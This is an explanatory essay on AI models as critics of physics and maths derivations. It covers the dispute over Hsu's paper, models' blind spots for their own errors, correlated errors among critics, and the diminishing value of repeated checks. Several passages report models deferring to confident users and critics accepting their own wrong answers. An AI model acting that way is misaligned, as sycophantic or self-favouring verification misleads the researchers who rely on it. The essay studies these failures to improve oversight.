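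Hsu had also argued that nonlinear evolution instantly entangles distant systems. Diósi replies that this happened in Hsu's earlier work because the nonlinearity there was non-local. By contrast, two unentangled spins stay unentangled under the local Hamiltonian $\lambda\langle Z_A\rangle Z_A+\lambda\langle Z_B\rangle Z_B$, because each term acts on only one spin.

Oppenheim regards faster-than-light signalling as a violation of relativity, whereas Diósi holds that the local theory loses causality but its equations still treat every slicing alike. Both positions contradict the paper's claim that the local theory fails the test.

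Nirmalya Kajuri, a physicist who discussed the dispute with both sides, took a middle position in *AI's First Physics Paper*. Kajuri found the idea neat and would have been impressed if a graduate student had proposed it, but accepted Oppenheim's objection. Kajuri added that the test catches two kinds of non-locality: the brackets in the formula are nonzero if the operator itself involves several points, and the $\delta$ terms are nonzero if only the average involves other points. The second kind is easy to overlook, so the test might still be useful for finding it. Kajuri also noted that, for the local theory, Hsu had shown only that distant operators might stop commuting.

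Kajuri also pointed to work from the 1990s in which Torre and Varadarajan showed that Tomonaga and Schwinger's approach breaks down when space has more than one dimension. Even for the simplest field, evolution between arbitrary slices generally does not correspond to a valid operator on the usual space of states. The paper's starting equation may therefore not be well defined. Hsu replied that the breakdown appears only when many small changes to the slice add up, while the test concerns the small changes themselves. Varadarajan, whose answer was relayed in the same exchange, said the small changes are ill-defined too. Hsu then suggested that the test might still be valid in a theory with a finite number of degrees of freedom, but this was not resolved in the exchange.

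The result for the Kaplan–Rajendran theory is uncertain for another reason. Fedida and Kent (November 2026) derived the same formula for a nonlinear theory of gravity in their paper *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* In their theory, the Hamiltonian at $x$ depends only on events from which light could have reached $x$. Pushing the slice forward at $y$ cannot change those events, so $\delta_y N_x$ is zero and the theory passes. GPT-5 had found a nonzero term for the Kaplan–Rajendran theory because $x$ and $y$ share part of their past. If Fedida and Kent's reasoning also applies to that theory, GPT-5 was wrong, and so were Gemini and Qwen-Max when they came to agree with it.

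### Why the checks missed the flaw

The paper's central formula is correct, but it applies to a different question from the one the paper addresses. Hsu asked the critics about equations and reasoning steps, so he did not direct them to check whether the test suited its purpose.

They could have made this comparison with two control cases. A test for nonlinearity should accept a linear theory and reject a nonlinear one that allows faster-than-light signals. Hsu's test rejects a linear non-local theory and accepts Weinberg's local theory, which is nonlinear and allows such signals. Each calculation takes a few lines. A critic would be more likely to try them if the solver had to record the test's purpose, just as Solver Agent requires it to record assumptions.

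The claim about instant entanglement was easier to catch because it is a false statement about a specific system. A short simulation of two spins would have contradicted it. The Torre–Varadarajan problem called for a literature search. Hsu did have the models search repeatedly, but the prompt he describes was about whether anyone had already published the test. A second search could have looked for known problems with the formalism.

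People missed the main flaw too. Hsu had worked on the subject for years, and the paper passed peer review. Even Oppenheim did not see the flaw at first. His *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) originally called the paper unnecessary and gave no reason to think it wrong. He updated the post on 7 December, after a closer look. The mathematician Peter Woit, who wrote about the case in *Theoretical Physics Slop*, thought only an expert who made some effort would find the flaws. In a comment there, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said that papers on the foundations of quantum mechanics often confuse non-locality with nonlinearity. If so, models may have learned the confusion from those papers, and an AI critic from another developer could make the same mistake.

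### What late agreement is worth

Oppenheim also asked three newer models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to review the paper. None found that the test measures the wrong property, though GPT-5.1 did notice that the paper added nothing new. Gemini praised it as a breakthrough until Oppenheim mentioned the earlier work, then reversed its assessment. All three accepted the main objection once he explained it, and GPT-5.1 wrote that his analysis had "landed on the crux of the issue".

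The missed flaw is evidence that these critics were unreliable on this kind of error, but it comes from a single paper, and Oppenheim gives neither the prompts nor the number of attempts. Their later agreement is much weaker evidence. A model may agree because it has followed the argument or because it tends to agree with users who sound confident. Raising a false objection could help distinguish these explanations, but Oppenheim does not report trying this.

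Suppose an objection has a 50% chance of being right, and the model accepts 95% of correct objections. The value of its agreement then depends on how often it accepts false ones:

| False objections the model accepts | Chance that an accepted objection is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 51% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 10% | 90% |

In the first row, the model's agreement tells the physicist almost nothing.

It would be easy to test whether a model defers to the user when it accepts an objection. In one fresh session, the model gets the paper with Oppenheim's objection. In another, it gets the paper with a false objection of similar length and confidence, for example that the test rejects ordinary local field theories because their Hamiltonians do not commute at a distance. They do commute, and those theories pass the test. A model that accepts both objections is deferring to the user. The trial should include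 several such pairs, because the result from one pair could be due to chance.

Oppenheim's second case tests the models a little better. A paper by Aziz and Howl in *Nature* claimed that classical gravity can produce entanglement, and Oppenheim and colleagues wrote a critique. In his experience, a model praises the paper and cannot find the errors even when told that it contains at least two significant mistakes. After reading the critique, it agrees that the paper is fatally flawed. The hint is more informative than the critique because the model still has to locate the errors. Giving the same hint about a sound paper would show whether the model invents errors to satisfy the user.

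The same caution applies to Hsu's rule of thumb. Gemini and Qwen-Max changed their answers on the Kaplan–Rajendran theory during repeated rounds of checking, perhaps because the reasoning persuaded them or because they deferred to it. The caution also applies to Oppenheim's reply, because he had Claude Opus 4.5 simulate a round of peer review on it. His objection is convincing because anyone can work through the six Hamiltonians and the singlet example.

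### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Oppenheim's test with models from 2026, which are far better at physics and may well find the flaw.

Physicists have continued to use models to check each other's work. The author's note in *Single-Instance Observables in the Sachdev-Ye-Kitaev Model* (2026) describes many cross-checks by several GPT and Claude models, including a final round with Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In *ai reviewer*, Malinowski (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 divide a physics paper into separate claims and check each one. To check a claim that a protocol amplifies local errors but suppresses global ones, the system simulated all possible errors at different error rates. The same approach could have exposed the problem with Hsu's claim about instant entanglement, but neither project measured how many conceptual errors the models missed.

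Repeating the test with Hsu's paper would no longer be fair, because Oppenheim's and Diósi's criticisms have been public since the winter of 2025–26 and a new model might remember them or find them online. A better test would use unpublished derivations. Some would have correct algebra but a result that answers a different question, and others would be sound, to measure false alarms.

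## Why a critic misses the errors its solver makes

A critic that does well on a general test can still miss its own solver's errors. Suppose it finds 90% of the wrong steps in a test with many solvers, but only 50% of those its own solver writes. It will miss about ten of 20 wrong steps by that solver, rather than the two expected from its test score. Errors that the solver makes and the critic misses are shared errors.

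Shared errors have at least two causes. One is that a model sometimes has the knowledge to spot a mistake but doesn't question text it has just written. GPT-5.6-Luna's line count may be an example. The model counted the fermion lines correctly, so it evidently knew the rule. It might have noticed its mistake with the vector lines if it had read the derivation in a new session without its earlier conversation.

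In other cases, the solver and the critic have learned the same error or lack the same knowledge. If both treat a formula that holds only in four dimensions as valid in any number, the critic will probably approve it in every new session.

### When a model doesn't question its own text

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested models with the same mistake in the user's message and in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. The aim was to distinguish errors that a model can't correct from errors that it can correct but doesn't. In Tsui's example, the mistake was answering 1 + 1 with 3. The model corrected it when it came from the user but not when it was in its own reply.

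Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

$$\text{blind spot} = 1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's own reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

On grade-school math problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% of the time when the error was in the model's own reply. This relative drop of 33% is the model's blind spot. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

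Tsui planted the errors, and 64.5% is the relative drop in successful corrections when the error moves from the user's message to the model's reply. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, misdescribes the figure as the share of self-generated errors that survive self-checking.

Tsui also tested errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the test. Presenting an error as someone else's therefore solved only a small part of the problem for these models. A critic might do somewhat better, because it only has to notice an error, not find the right answer.

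The blind spot seems to come from training. Typical fine-tuning data for models without reasoning training contain almost no passages in which the writer notices a mistake and goes back, while the data that reasoning models generate contain many. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89%. The model's internal representation of who wrote the text also affects whether it corrects errors. When Tsui shifted the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B toward those for a user's message, the model corrected 26% of the planted errors in its own replies to grade-school problems, up from 2%.

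Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model was slightly better at correcting errors in its own reply than in the user's message. Most critics today are reasoning models, so a fresh context will probably help them less than the 64.5% figure suggests, but it's still worth using because it takes little effort.

### When a fresh context doesn't help

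In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour their own errors even in a fresh context. They had six small open models answer questions about medical images and kept 20,394 of the wrong answers. Each model then judged all these answers, including its own, without being told which model had written them.

Simply comparing acceptance rates could mislead, because a lenient critic accepts many errors from every model, including its own, and some models write errors that are hard for every critic to detect. Jin and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that adjusts for both effects and gives an odds ratio for each critic.

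The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If a critic accepts 50% of wrong answers by other models, its odds of accepting one are 1. An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds are three times as high for its own comparable wrong answers. It would accept 75% of those, since 0.75/0.25 is 3. All six critics had odds ratios well above 1:

| Critic | Odds ratio | Own errors accepted, if it accepts 50% of comparable errors by others |
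|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 70% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 90% |

The last column is only an illustration. It also shows that an odds ratio of 8.53 doesn't make acceptance 8.53 times as likely.

Jin and colleagues used 1,200 answers, half of them correct, to test whether models simply favour their own answers for their style, whether right or wrong. The models favoured their own correct answers, but on average they favoured their own wrong answers by 7 percentage points more. This difference ranged from 26 points for Gemma to −7 for Phi-4, and the researchers say they have not identified the mechanism.

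Shared knowledge could still explain why a critic misses its solver's errors, even if the critic also prefers its own correct answers. A critic that solves the problem again and compares answers will favour its own earlier ones whether they are right or wrong, because it tends to reach the same conclusion twice.

A further experiment supports this explanation. The models answered the questions again in a fresh context. Of 1,503 answers that had been wrong, 76% repeated the same or a compatible error, 16% had a different or unclear error, and 8% were right. Since the models couldn't see their earlier answers, the repeated errors must have come from their knowledge or their reading of the image.

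Such errors also persist through repeated feedback. After five rounds in which the solver received the critic's verdict, between 67% and 96% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong but accepted by the critic. At most 6% had been corrected.

A strong critic of physics derivations would probably do better than these numbers. The models were small, and a model that misreads a scan may have nothing else to check, whereas a critic can test algebra in several ways. But a physics critic that is wrong about when an approximation holds may also have nothing else to check.

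Training a model on a new answer doesn't always remove the old one either. In *The Future of Facts*, researchers taught models invented facts, such as the name of a medicine that cures an imaginary disease, then trained them on a different answer. When asked the question, the models gave the new answer, but they still accepted either answer as correct when shown it.

If the same is true of physics knowledge, a critic could accept an outdated formula that it would no longer write itself. The 2006 stability condition that Tooby-Smith corrected could be such a case, since it had been widely cited for two decades. A critic that had learned both the original and the correction might accept either one, but nobody seems to have tested this.

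### Strong solvers leave fewer clues

Shared errors become a bigger problem as solvers improve. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model judge solutions by all 15. They compared error detection on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so that the strong solvers' errors didn't come only from harder problems.

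In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Both Qwen models come from Alibaba, so shared training could explain some of the drop. But nearly all the critics, including those from other developers, found a smaller share of errors as the solvers became stronger.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kinds of errors solvers make. Weak solvers often produce solutions that contradict themselves, which a critic can detect without being able to solve the problem. Strong solvers more often make one early mistake, such as leaving out a case, and the later steps follow consistently from it. Using a separate model as a judge, the researchers confirmed that errors visible on the surface became rarer as solvers improved.

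A critic may therefore accept as many wrong solutions from a strong solver as from a weak one. Suppose a weak solver gets 50 of 100 problems wrong and a strong one gets 20 wrong. With the detection rates above, the critic accepts 16 wrong solutions from the weak solver and about 17 from the strong one. The strong solver still gives far more correct answers, but the critic catches only about 3 of its errors, compared with 34 of the weak solver's.

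A critic may come to share the solver's error by solving the problem itself. Critics in the study often did this and compared their result with the solver's. In 39% of the cases where they wrongly rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, their own working contained a mistake. If a critic instead made the same mistake as the solver, the two results would agree and the critic would accept the wrong solution.

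### How often different models make the same mistakes

If shared knowledge is the problem, a critic from another developer should help only to the extent that it has learned different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

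Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often, but accuracy mattered more. Pairs of models in the set of 71 that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues also found in 2025, using a different measure of similarity, that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

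Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models had chosen the same "wrong" answer. In six, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions were rare in that test, but as models improve, faulty questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors. In the Yale audit of physics benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the apparent errors.

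Models also share real mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was attractive. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers as judges. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer for each pair. The correlation between two models' errors, which is 1 if they err on exactly the same pairs and 0 if their errors are unrelated, averaged 0.39. According to a standard formula from survey statistics, nine judges with this correlation provide about as much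 information as two independent ones.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Using models from different developers barely helped, since the average correlation between errors was 0.39 for models from different developers and about 0.44 for models from the same one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

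Other studies disagree on how much a different model family helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check labels for online shopping, found that judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing families did not make errors independent when all the judges used the same prompt. A critic from another family seems better than a second copy of the solver, but its errors will still overlap with the solver's.

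### Why one study found much less overlap

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) reported a result that seems to contradict this. They gave models a long research report or the record of a coding task, and asked whether it met a specific requirement. The errors of three leading critics (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7) overlapped by an average of only 16.1% for the research reports and 20.6% for the coding tasks.

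Overlap and correlation are different measures. Overlap is usually the number of errors two critics share, divided by the number that at least one of them makes. It depends heavily on how often the critics err. If each errs on 325 of 1,000 items, about the average in Kohli's study, they would share about 106 errors by chance, an overlap of 19%. If each errs on only 74, they would share five or six by chance, an overlap of 4%.

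The table puts the results on the same scale, assuming that Peng and colleagues used the usual definition of overlap. Their error rates are estimates from the critics' balanced accuracy, so the numbers based on them are rough:

| | Sentence pairs | Research reports | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 32% | 7% | 13% |
| Overlap expected by chance | 19% | 4% | 7% |
| Actual overlap | 42% (converted) | 16% | 21% |
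| Correlation between errors | 0.39 | 0.22 (converted) | 0.24 (converted) |

The leading critics shared nearly four times as many errors on research reports as they would have if their errors were independent. Their errors were still less similar than those in Kohli's study.

Their higher accuracy doesn't explain the remaining difference. When Kohli's nine models chose the better of two replies, their majority vote was right 93% of the time, but their errors still had a correlation of 0.44.

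Unclear questions may explain some of it. Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous requirements, while Kohli deliberately included sentence pairs that people disagreed about. Several models may give the same reasonable answer to such a pair and all be marked wrong. On the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli's result implies a correlation of about 0.30.

Critics' errors also overlap less when the critics differ in strictness. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while the other two critics sometimes overlooked missing steps. A strict critic errs mostly by rejecting correct work (false alarms) and a lenient one by accepting wrong work (false acceptances), so their errors tend to fall on different items. Low overlap can therefore hide shared false acceptances, the errors that matter most. Suppose a strict critic makes 18 false alarms and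 2 false acceptances, and a lenient one makes 2 false alarms and 18 false acceptances. If each critic's two rarer mistakes are among the other's 18, they share 4 of 36 errors, an overlap of only 11%, even though the lenient critic accepts every wrong item that the strict one accepts.

The length of the material may matter too. The records of the coding tasks averaged about 49,000 tokens, and different models may well overlook different passages in a text that long. A pair of sentences is too short for a model to overlook anything, so most errors there come from misunderstanding the words. A critic can make both kinds of error in a physics derivation, by losing track of a sign over many pages or by misunderstanding a single line.

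Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong. For critics that only accept or reject each step, the figure would always be 100%, because there is only one wrong verdict on each step.

### Which physics errors are likely to be shared

Nobody seems to have measured which errors in physics derivations solvers and critics share. The table is an inference from the studies above and from the physics examples in earlier sections:

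| Error | Likely to be shared? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in a long calculation | Less likely | A second model may not slip in the same place, and software can recompute the step |
| Answer to a neighbouring question | Less likely | A critic that rereads the question can compare it with the answer |
| Familiar textbook result in place of the one requested | Likely | Both models have seen the familiar result many times |
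| Approximation or theorem used where it doesn't apply | Likely | Textbooks and papers often leave the conditions unstated |
| Mistake copied from the literature | Very likely | Both models may have learned it from the same papers |
| Missing argument | Likely | Neither model may notice an assumption that both take for granted |

Gao and colleagues' SymPy critic, which was the same model as the solver, fits this pattern. It caught the slips in the dark matter problem but confirmed the misapplied formula in the particle creation problem. These are only two examples, and the critic had software to help with the first.

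Shared errors could become a bigger problem as models improve, because a larger share of the stronger models' errors on QFT-Bench came from substituting a textbook result. A critic that expects the same result may accept the answer. Using several model families may not be enough to catch shared errors, as the disputed paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics showed.

It is less clear why critics overlook missing arguments. When Park and colleagues ran a model repeatedly, it overlooked many of the same omissions each time, but that doesn't show whether a different model would have found them.

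A physics group can measure shared errors with a small version of Jin and colleagues' experiment. It collects wrong steps from two solvers, removes the names, and has both models judge all of them in fresh contexts. With 100 wrong steps from each solver, the results might look like this:

| Critic | Accepts wrong steps by model A | Accepts wrong steps by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 20 |
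| Model B | 15 | 35 |

Here, each model accepts more of its own errors than of the other's, and A also accepts more of its own errors than B does. If A had accepted 40 errors from each solver, it would just be a lenient critic. The group can then hide the steps that each model wrongly accepted in its own work and have that model derive them again. If the same mistakes come back, another fresh context is unlikely to help.

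## How much each further check adds

A group can run the same critic several times and trust a derivation only if every run accepts it. Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline requires all five runs to accept. Shao and colleagues ended their search for a proof early only if one passed all 64 checks by the same model. The value of unanimous acceptance depends on how often a later check catches an error that the earlier ones missed.

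### If the checks are independent

Suppose a solver writes 1,000 solutions and half are wrong. A check accepts all the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. After one check, 500 correct and 150 wrong solutions remain, so 76.9% of the accepted solutions are correct. This share is the reliability of an acceptance. If a second check also accepts all the correct solutions and 30% of the remaining wrong ones, 45 wrong solutions remain and reliability rises to 91.7%.

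The general rule is simplest in odds, the number of correct solutions for each wrong one. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, shows that an acceptance multiplies the odds by $t/w$, where $t$ is the share of correct solutions that the check accepts and $w$ is the share of wrong ones. After $k$ independent checks,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before}\times\left(\frac{t}{w}\right)^k$$

In the example, the odds start at 1 and each acceptance multiplies them by 1/0.3, or 3.33. Five acceptances raise them to about 412, a reliability of 99.8%. A check that accepts wrong solutions as often as correct ones has a factor of 1, so the physicist learns nothing from its acceptance.

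### Why later checks catch less

The rule assumes that every wrong solution has the same 30% chance of passing each check, but some errors are easier to catch than others. A critic might catch a dropped factor almost every time but rarely notice a theorem used where it doesn't apply. The first check or two would then remove nearly all the dropped factors, and the errors left for later checks would mostly be ones this critic is bad at finding.

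Take 100 wrong solutions. The critic accepts 80 of them (the easy errors) 17.5% of the time and the other 20 (the hard errors) 80% of the time, so a single check still accepts 30% on average:

| Checks passed | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | Share of these that the next check accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 30% |
| 1 | 14 | 16 | 51% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 12.8 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 10.2 | 77% |

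The critic is the same in every row, but the errors it reads get harder.

In July 2026, Han turned this idea into a formula. Each error has its own chance of passing a check, and these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The formula needs only the average chance $\bar w$ and the correlation $\rho$ between two checks of the same wrong solution. Among errors that have already passed $j$ checks, the next check accepts the share

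$$s_j = \frac{\bar w\,(1-\rho)+j\rho}{1-\rho+j\rho}$$

With $\bar w = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.3$, this gives 30% for the first check, 51% for the second, 62% for the third and 86% for the tenth. Multiplying these shares together gives the number of wrong solutions left. For the original 1,000 solutions, 500 of them wrong:

| Checks | Wrong solutions left | Reliability | Reliability if the checks were independent |
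|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 77 | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 48 | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 25 | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 9 | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

The first check removes 350 wrong solutions, the second 74, the fifth about 9 and the tenth between 1 and 2. Someone who assumed the checks were independent would underestimate the share of accepted solutions that are wrong by a factor of 20 after five checks and about 3,000 after ten. Reaching a reliability of 99.9% takes about 65 checks with a correlation of 0.3, compared with six if they were independent.

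### Errors the critic never sees

In that calculation, every error has some chance of being caught, so reliability keeps rising towards 100%. A critic may also have a blind spot, a set of errors that it accepts every time. If 10% of the 500 wrong solutions are of this sort, 50 of them will survive any number of checks, and reliability cannot pass 500/550, or about 91%. In general, if a share $p$ of the solutions is correct before checking and the critic never sees a share $u$ of the errors, the ceiling is

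$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,u}$$

For a solver that gets 80% of its problems wrong, the same blind spot puts the ceiling at 71%.

A critic can reach the ceiling in a few checks. Suppose each check has an independent 22% chance of accepting any error in the other 90%, so that a single check still accepts about 30% of all errors. Three checks then give a reliability of 90.1%, and all further checks together add less than one percentage point.

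It takes many verdicts to confirm a blind spot, an error that the critic always accepts. An error that it accepts 97% of the time will pass five checks in a row 86% of the time, but 50 in a row only 22% of the time. Han simulated a critic that always accepts 10% of errors and another that accepts those same errors 97% of the time. Their ceilings are 91% and 100%, but their data looked almost identical with five verdicts per error. With 50 verdicts per error, the two were easy to tell apart.

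### Estimating the correlation from two verdicts

The correlation is much cheaper to measure than the ceiling. A group needs a set of derivations that it knows to be wrong, and two verdicts on each from fresh runs of the critic. Let $m_1$ be the share of derivations that a single check accepts and $m_2$ the share that both checks accept. Then

$$\rho = \frac{m_2-m_1^2}{m_1(1-m_1)}$$

Suppose there are 200 wrong derivations, each check accepts 60, and both accept the same 31. Then $m_1$ is 0.30 and $m_2$ is 0.155, so

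$$\rho = \frac{0.155-0.09}{0.21} \approx 0.31$$

Independent checks would both have accepted only about 18.

With 200 derivations, the estimate is rough. The true correlation would probably lie between about 0.17 and 0.45, so reliability after five checks could be anywhere from 92% to 98%. This range still excludes the 99.8% expected if the checks were independent.

Two verdicts also say little about what happens after many checks. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) makes the same point about majority votes: two answers per question limit how accuracy can change with more votes, but several different curves remain possible. The three hypothetical critics below all accept 30% of wrong solutions, with a correlation of about 0.3. Half the solutions are wrong, as before:

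| How the critic treats errors | Reliability after 2 checks | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances follow Han's beta distribution | 87% | 95% | 98% |
| Accepts 20% of errors 80% of the time, and the rest 17.5% of the time | 87% | 94% | 98% |
| Always accepts 11% of errors, and the rest 21% of the time | 87% | 90% | 90% |

Only the last critic has a blind spot, and the first two verdicts don't reveal it. A group that plans to rely on ten checks should therefore collect ten or more verdicts on at least some of its wrong derivations.

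The wrong derivations must come from the solver whose work the critic will check, because a critic's recall differs from one solver to another. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini check answers to grade-school math problems by Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers by the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 55% of those by the 14-billion-parameter model. If half the answers were wrong and the critic accepted every correct one, 89% of the answers it accepted from the small model would be correct, compared with 65% from the larger one. A group that measured the critic on the small model's errors would badly overestimate its ability to catch the larger model's errors.

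The critic's own verdicts cannot replace this measurement. In another experiment, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a solver on corrected versions of the answers that its critic had rejected. The retraining made the solver worse, but the error rate calculated from the critic's verdicts stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

### When more checks lower reliability

So far, we have assumed that the critic accepts every correct solution. A real critic sometimes rejects correct solutions, and each further check gives it another chance to do so. A further check improves reliability only if it accepts the remaining correct solutions at a higher rate than the remaining wrong ones.

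Han gives an example in which this stops being true. The critic accepts 30% of wrong solutions on average, with a correlation of 0.3 as before, and 67% of correct ones. Its chance of accepting a correct solution also varies, but there are very few that it accepts almost every time. Starting from 500 correct and 500 wrong solutions:

| Checks | Correct solutions left | Wrong solutions left | Reliability |
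|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 150 | 69.0% |
| 2 | 231 | 77 | 75.1% |
| 5 | 91 | 25 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 28 | 9 | 75.1% |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 62.3% |

Reliability peaks at five checks. The sixth accepts 76% of the remaining correct solutions and 78% of the remaining wrong ones, so it slightly lowers reliability. If the checks were independent, reliability would keep rising, because a single check accepts correct solutions more than twice as often as wrong ones.

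In physics, further checks could plausibly flag more correct derivations while still missing some wrong ones. Most correct derivations leave some assumption unstated, so a strict critic that reads them often enough can object to nearly all of them. But when a derivation applies a familiar formula outside the range where it holds, the critic may miss the error every time.

A critic that rejects a third of correct work is unusually harsh. If it instead rejects 10% of correct solutions at each check, independently of the other checks, and treats errors as before, reliability rises until the fourteenth check, where it reaches about 95%. By then the critic has rejected 77% of the correct solutions.

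By Han's formula, false alarms lower accuracy even if the solver can keep trying until a solution passes, though Han writes that they only add time. The loop returns the first solution that passes, and with 20 checks only 62% of passing solutions in the table are correct. Without false alarms, 99.4% would be.

### Tests on real critics

Han tested the method on simulated data. A model fitted to eight verdicts on each of 4,000 simulated errors predicted a reliability of 95.4% after five checks, close to the true value of 95.3%. But the simulation followed the model's own assumptions, so the test shows that the estimates work when those assumptions hold, not that real critics meet them. One assumption is that the verdicts are exchangeable, meaning that any check could take the place of any other. This is reasonable for repeated runs of one critic but fails for a panel of different models, because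 an error that is hard for one model may be easy for another.

The closest real test comes from olympiad mathematics. In September 2026, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, described a system built from three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the original model, one fine-tuned on example proofs and critiques, and one trained by reinforcement learning. Each version checked the same 300 proofs eight times. Three models from other developers (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) served as a jury and decided which proofs were correct. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

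| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted (of 177) | Correct proofs accepted (of 123) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 8 of 8 | 56 | 95 | 63% |
| Reinforcement-learning model, 8 of 8 | 22 | 44 | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model, 8 of 8 | 8 | 38 | 83% |
| Fine-tuned and original, 16 of 16 | 6 | 30 | 83% |
| Fine-tuned and reinforcement-learning, 16 of 16 | 2 | 23 | 92% |
| The same two models, at least 14 of 16 | 30 | 50 | 62% |
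| All three, 24 of 24 | 2 | 21 | 91% |

The wrong proofs that the fine-tuned model accepted were also harder for the other models to catch. The original model accepted 32% of all the wrong proofs but six of the eight (75%) that the fine-tuned model had accepted. The reinforcement-learning model accepted 12% of all the wrong proofs but two of those eight (25%). Eight proofs are too few for precise percentages, but both differences are in the direction Han's argument predicts.

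The last row also includes a small real case where extra checks did harm. Adding the original model's eight checks to the other 16 removed two correct proofs and no wrong ones. Of the two wrong proofs that passed all 24 checks, one had only a minor formal flaw. The other relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its answer.

The jury may also have missed errors, so the true number of wrong proofs accepted may be higher than the table shows. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the system's critics and the jury both scored its solutions at roughly 32 points, while the official graders gave 30. The difference came from two problems where the models gave credit that the graders withheld. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot the models share.

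Critics also repeat false alarms from one check to the next. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) rejected a proof if any of several checks found a flaw. They scored this method by the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. With GPT-5 mini as the critic, going from one check to 12 raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87 and the cost per proof from 0.6 to 7 cents. Taking a majority vote instead barely changed the score.

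A single check accepted 92% of the proofs labeled correct. If false alarms were independent across checks, only 38% of these proofs would have passed all 12. At least 77% must have passed to produce a score of 0.87. The critic was therefore repeatedly rejecting many of the same proofs, sometimes with good reason. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 supposedly correct proofs that GPT-5 mini had rejected under a related method, which also examines the proof in smaller pieces. Ten contained critical errors that the human graders had missed, and only four of the rejections were groundless. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 rejections were groundless. With a strong critic, some of the apparent harm from extra checks therefore comes from flawed proofs that graders mislabeled as correct.

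Unanimous agreement among different models is also weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. In Kohli's study of sentence pairs, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 pairs and were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

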